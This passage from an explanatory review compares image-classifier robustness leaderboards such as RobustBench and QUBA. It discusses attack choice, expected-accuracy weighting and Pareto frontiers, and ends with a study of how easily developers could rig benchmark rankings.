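| Plain single-step training | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s | 16.62% | 14.87% |

The best single-step methods come within half a point of the best multi-step result on CIFAR-10, in less than half the time. A ranking by robust accuracy alone would place them slightly lower and would not reflect the shorter time.

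The table also shows that one training detail, weight averaging, added 6.2 points to PGD training with almost no extra computation. With weight averaging, the network is tested using a running average of its weights instead of their final values. The gain is nearly as large as the rise in the leaderboard's record between 2021 and 2024. If one team uses weight averaging and another doesn't, comparing their results doesn't show which method is better.

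Pan and Yao's own comparison also has this problem to some extent. They write that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training with and without it. They conclude that single-step methods can surpass PGD training, but the margin is wide only against the version without averaging. Against the version with averaging, LIET leads by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between runs. Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET, and a single set of training conditions may suit some methods better than others.

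They also warn, citing their own earlier study, that if a generator produces hundreds of millions of synthetic images, some may closely resemble test images, which would make robust accuracy look too high. This would affect the leading entries most, but the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Are developers fitting their models to AutoAttack?

Any fixed test can lead developers to improve the score without improving what the test is meant to measure. The clearest evidence comes from three entries with unusual components that appeared after AutoAttack: the network with differential equations and two MeanSparse networks. Their scores fell by about two to seven points under further attacks. This can happen without bad intentions, because a developer who tries several components and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to keep components that AutoAttack attacks poorly.

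The evidence is weaker for conventional networks. Talluri summarises work in which a newer attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and another study in which TRADES masked gradients under certain training settings. But that count doesn't measure how large the differences were, and additional attacks on conventional RobustBench entries have usually changed the score by about a tenth of a point or less.

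Developers can also tune their models to the test images. Bartoldson and colleagues chose batch sizes and learning rates by accuracy on attacked test images, whereas Pan and Yao set aside part of the training data for such choices. Using the test images this way probably introduces little bias when there are only a few settings to choose from and 10,000 images.

Heavy reliance on one dataset may matter more. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, 81 of its 101 ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entries were for CIFAR-10. In Bunzel's 2026 count the share was lower, at 118 of 186. Researchers already preferred CIFAR-10, where adversarial training takes relatively little compute, before the leaderboard existed. A high rank on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other data. In Pan and Yao's tests, NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all the methods on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

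### Why has there been no new leader since 2024?

The slowdown on the main board began before 2024. Only 14 of its 98 robust entries have a publication date of 2023 or later. One likely reason is the expense of training. To take first place, a team has to match a training run of more than 10²¹ operations, and the scaling formula predicts small gains from going further. A group with a good idea but a modest budget can't expect to reach the top, so it has less reason to submit.

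Other explanations are unrelated to the rules. Many researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models, and the maintainers may have had less time to process new entries. The board also depends on developers to submit their work, so a stronger network could exist without appearing there. Work on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers continued in 2026, but *TARO* and *AMRM-Pure* concern purification, which the rules exclude, and the *FastAT Benchmark* compares training methods on a network too small to compete for first place.

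## Would another way of scoring change which model comes first?

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy alone, which suits a user who expects an attack on every input. If attackers alter only some inputs, a model lower on the list may make fewer mistakes overall.

### Expected accuracy

When attackers alter a share q of the inputs, a model's expected accuracy is (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy.

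Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, call this weighted robust accuracy. They used it to prove that simple rules, such as "a stop sign is an octagon", can improve a road-sign classifier under certain conditions. Because the measure is a single number, they could state the improvement as one inequality.

If one model leads by c points of clean accuracy and another by r points of robust accuracy, they break even at q = c/(c + r). MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, has 1.51 points more clean accuracy than the CIFAR-10 leader and 4.00 points less robust accuracy. It therefore has the higher expected accuracy while q is below 1.51/5.51, or about 27%. Expected accuracy for four entries on the main board is:

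| Share of inputs attacked | Leader | MixedNUTS | Adaptive smoothing | Vanilla model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.68% | 95.19% | 95.23% | 94.78% |
| 1% | 93.48% | 94.94% | 94.96% | 93.83% |
| 10% | 91.68% | 92.64% | 92.51% | 85.30% |
| 30% | 87.69% | 87.55% | 87.08% | 66.35% |
| 100% | 73.71% | 69.71% | 68.06% | 0% |

The vanilla model beats the leader only while q is below about 1.5%, and it never beats MixedNUTS. But this model is a weak example of a vanilla model. The accurate network inside MixedNUTS has 98.50% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and would beat every model in the table while q was below about 4.5%.

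Robust accuracy alone is a worse guide on the other datasets. These are the break-even shares for the MixedNUTS networks that Bai and colleagues built:

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS beats the board's leader below | 27% | 90% | 71% |
| Its accurate network alone beats MixedNUTS below | 4.5% | 17% | 7.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the leader is the better choice only if attackers alter more than nine inputs in ten.

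These shares are rough. If the two CIFAR-10 models had been tested on separate samples of 10,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the 27% would run from about 15% to 40%. The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- Every attack is as strong as the ones behind the leaderboard's scores. If half the attempts did nothing and the rest were at full strength, the break-even shares would double, and MixedNUTS would stay ahead of the CIFAR-10 leader up to about 55%.
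- Every error costs the same. If an error under attack did ten times as much harm, MixedNUTS would be the better choice only below 3.6%, and the vanilla model would beat the leader only below 0.15%.
- Attackers choose inputs at random, and equally often for every model. Real attackers may pick the easiest inputs, and a model that always fails may attract more of them.

### The Pareto frontier

If one model has higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than another, it has higher expected accuracy at every q, so ranking the two doesn't require an estimate of q. The models that no other model beats on both accuracies form the Pareto frontier.

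Only three of the 99 entries on the April 2026 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board are on the frontier of clean accuracy and best known robust accuracy: the leader, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing. The leader beats 92 of the other 96 on both measures, and MixedNUTS beats the remaining four, including the vanilla model.

Adaptive smoothing has the highest expected accuracy on the board when q is below about 2.4%, MixedNUTS from there to 27%, and the leader above that. Adaptive smoothing's place is precarious because it correctly classifies only four more clean pictures out of 10,000 than MixedNUTS does.

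A model can also be on the frontier without ever coming first. Suppose a model had 94.0% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy. It would join the frontier, since none of the three models beats it on both measures. But it would beat the leader only if robust accuracy had less than about 16% of the weight, and MixedNUTS only if that weight were more than about 34%, so at least one of them would always be ahead of it.

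The frontier's reliability depends on the attacks used to measure robust accuracy. If it were drawn from the AutoAttack column instead of the best known scores, it would have five models, adding the top MeanSparse network and the network based on differential equations. Both lost several points under later attacks.

### Nine qualities in one score

Hesse and colleagues combined far more than two measures. They scored their 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities:

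- Clean accuracy.
- Accuracy under attack, on corrupted pictures and on pictures from other domains such as sketches, each divided by clean accuracy.
- Calibration error.
- Class balance, which is higher when accuracy and confidence vary less between classes.
- Object focus, which falls if accuracy drops when a picture's background is replaced with one from another class.
- Shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture belongs to another class.
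- The number of parameters, as a stand-in for computing cost.

Their combined score, QUBA, first converts each result to a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations it lies from the average model:

QUBA = Σᵢ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's result on quality i, wᵢ is that quality's weight, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' results on it, leaving out the top and bottom tenth. Calibration error and parameter count enter with a minus sign. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, and the other four qualities have 1 each. Clean accuracy therefore makes up a sixth of the total weight, and resistance to attack makes up only an eighteenth.

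Hesse and colleagues considered averaging each model's ranks instead. They rejected this because ranks ignore the size of the differences between models and change whenever someone adds a model.

They also compared groups of similar models to see how training affects each quality. The average results before and after each change were:

| Change | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Corrupted | Other domains | Calibration error | Class balance |
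|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set (Transformers) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Self-supervised, all layers then tuned | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
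| Self-supervised, last layer only | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
| Semi-supervised | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.0048 → 0.0059 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| A1 recipe (600 passes through the data) | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Vision-language model | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 | 0.79 → 0.90 |

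Self-supervised models first learn from unlabelled pictures, while semi-supervised models learn from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled ones. Self-supervised learning followed by tuning the whole network improved almost everything except calibration. Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack the most and raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72, but it lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

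The five models with the highest QUBA scores were all trained with self-supervised or semi-supervised learning. EVA02-B/14 came first with a score of 1.08, while the widely used ResNet-50 ranked 214th. Doubling the weight of one quality, or of a related group, usually left the top five fairly stable. The exception was class balance, where the Hiera family of models dominated.

### How much the attack matters

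The ranking depends much more on the choice of attack. Hesse and colleagues used the single-step fast gradient sign method and ten steps of PGD, both at 8/255, and took the geometric mean of the two results. A model that keeps 48% of its clean accuracy under the single-step attack and 3% under PGD scores 0.12, although PGD fools it almost every time. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on the single-step attack, which was never meant as a strong test.

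When Hesse and colleagues switched to AutoAttack, adversarially trained models replaced the entire top five. The new five had 73% to 77% clean accuracy, compared with 85% to 88% for the old ones. The scoring weights stayed the same, but almost every ordinary model scored close to zero under AutoAttack, so the standard deviation of accuracy under attack fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Each point of that accuracy then added almost four times as much to a model's total score. One of the new top five, a ConvNeXt-B, scored 0.72 under AutoAttack, roughly 23 standard deviations above the mean. Although accuracy under attack had only an eighteenth of the weight, it contributed about 1.3 of the model's total score of 1.45.

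Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark, and note that different weights would easily offset its effect. They report that their other conclusions barely change under AutoAttack, but the A1 recipe is an exception. It appears to make models almost as robust as adversarial training does when the benchmark's weaker attacks are used (0.47 versus 0.52), but under AutoAttack its models score 0.05 and the adversarially trained ones 0.68. The recipe probably makes the weaker attacks fail without making the models much more robust.

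The two protocols probably also use different perturbation budgets, because adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks. That would be very surprising at the same budget. AutoAttack may have run at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.

The weak attacks also affect another of the study's findings. Across the 326 models, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to resist attacks better, which Hesse and colleagues count as evidence against a trade-off. But most of these models have almost no robustness under AutoAttack, and adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy in the matched comparison.

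### One number or several?

A single score gives every pair of models a clear order. If the organisers fix the formula in advance, it also stops developers from picking whichever measure makes their own model look best. With several measures, the developers of more models can claim an advantage. For example, adding network size as a third measure would put the small ResNet-18 with 58.50% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 frontier, because every model that beats it on both accuracies is larger.

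The argument for reporting clean and robust accuracy separately is that users face different risks. Attackers may never target a photo-sorting program, but many may target a filter for banned images. Any single score assumes how much of one accuracy makes up for a loss in the other, and readers may not notice that assumption. Bunzel declined to combine the two for a similar reason, calling the trade-off two-dimensional.

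Giving clean and robust accuracy equal weight, as *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) does, amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of all inputs. On CIFAR-10, the paper's normally trained network (93.35% clean, 0% robust) scores 46.68%, and an adversarially trained one (83.87% clean, 43.43% robust) scores 63.65%. The normally trained network would rank first for any user who expects attacks on fewer than about 18% of inputs.

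RobustBench's ranking also has a built-in weight, since it matches the ranking by expected accuracy at q = 100%. The leaderboard lists both accuracies, so readers can apply a different weight. QUBA is harder to adjust by hand, though Hesse and colleagues publish the results for every model and quality.

### Which scores are easiest to game?

The way a leaderboard combines results also affects how easily a developer can reach first place by training for particular tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues studied this for language models in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). They treated each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher. For each model, they calculated the fewest tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place.

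Under a simple average, the best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. For example, a model that averages 60% over ten tasks trails a leader that averages 70% by 100 points in total. If the model scores 40% on one task and 50% on another, raising both scores to 100% would add 110 points and put it first.

Mean win rate works differently. It takes the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, then averages those shares, so a huge gain on one task counts only for the rivals it overtakes there. Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. For the median model, the number of tasks needed was:

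| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks. There is less evidence of this for models already near the top, which have the most to gain from cheating. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place by training on five or fewer subjects when ranked by average score, compared with one when ranked by mean win rate. The calculations assume that training on a task gives a model a perfect score on that task and doesn't change its other scores, which makes cheating look easier than it is.

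A serious drawback of mean win rate is that the order of two models can depend on which others are on the list. This happens on RobustBench's main board if clean accuracy and best known robust accuracy are treated as two tasks. The board's leader ranks seventh on clean accuracy and first on robust accuracy, and MixedNUTS ranks second and sixth, so they tie for first place. Removing the vanilla model would put the leader ahead, while removing the runner-up, a modified copy of the leader, would put MixedNUTS ahead. Pairwise majority also ties them, because each is ahead on one of the two measures.

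The study's results therefore apply poorly to a leaderboard with two accuracies. Its assumption that training for one task leaves the others unchanged also fails here, since adversarial training usually changes both accuracies. Robust accuracy is partly protected because a defence gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

The corruption leaderboards are more like the language benchmarks, because training on one of the test corruptions can raise a model's average. Using mean win rate would limit that benefit, but the ranking would then depend on which other models were on the leaderboard.
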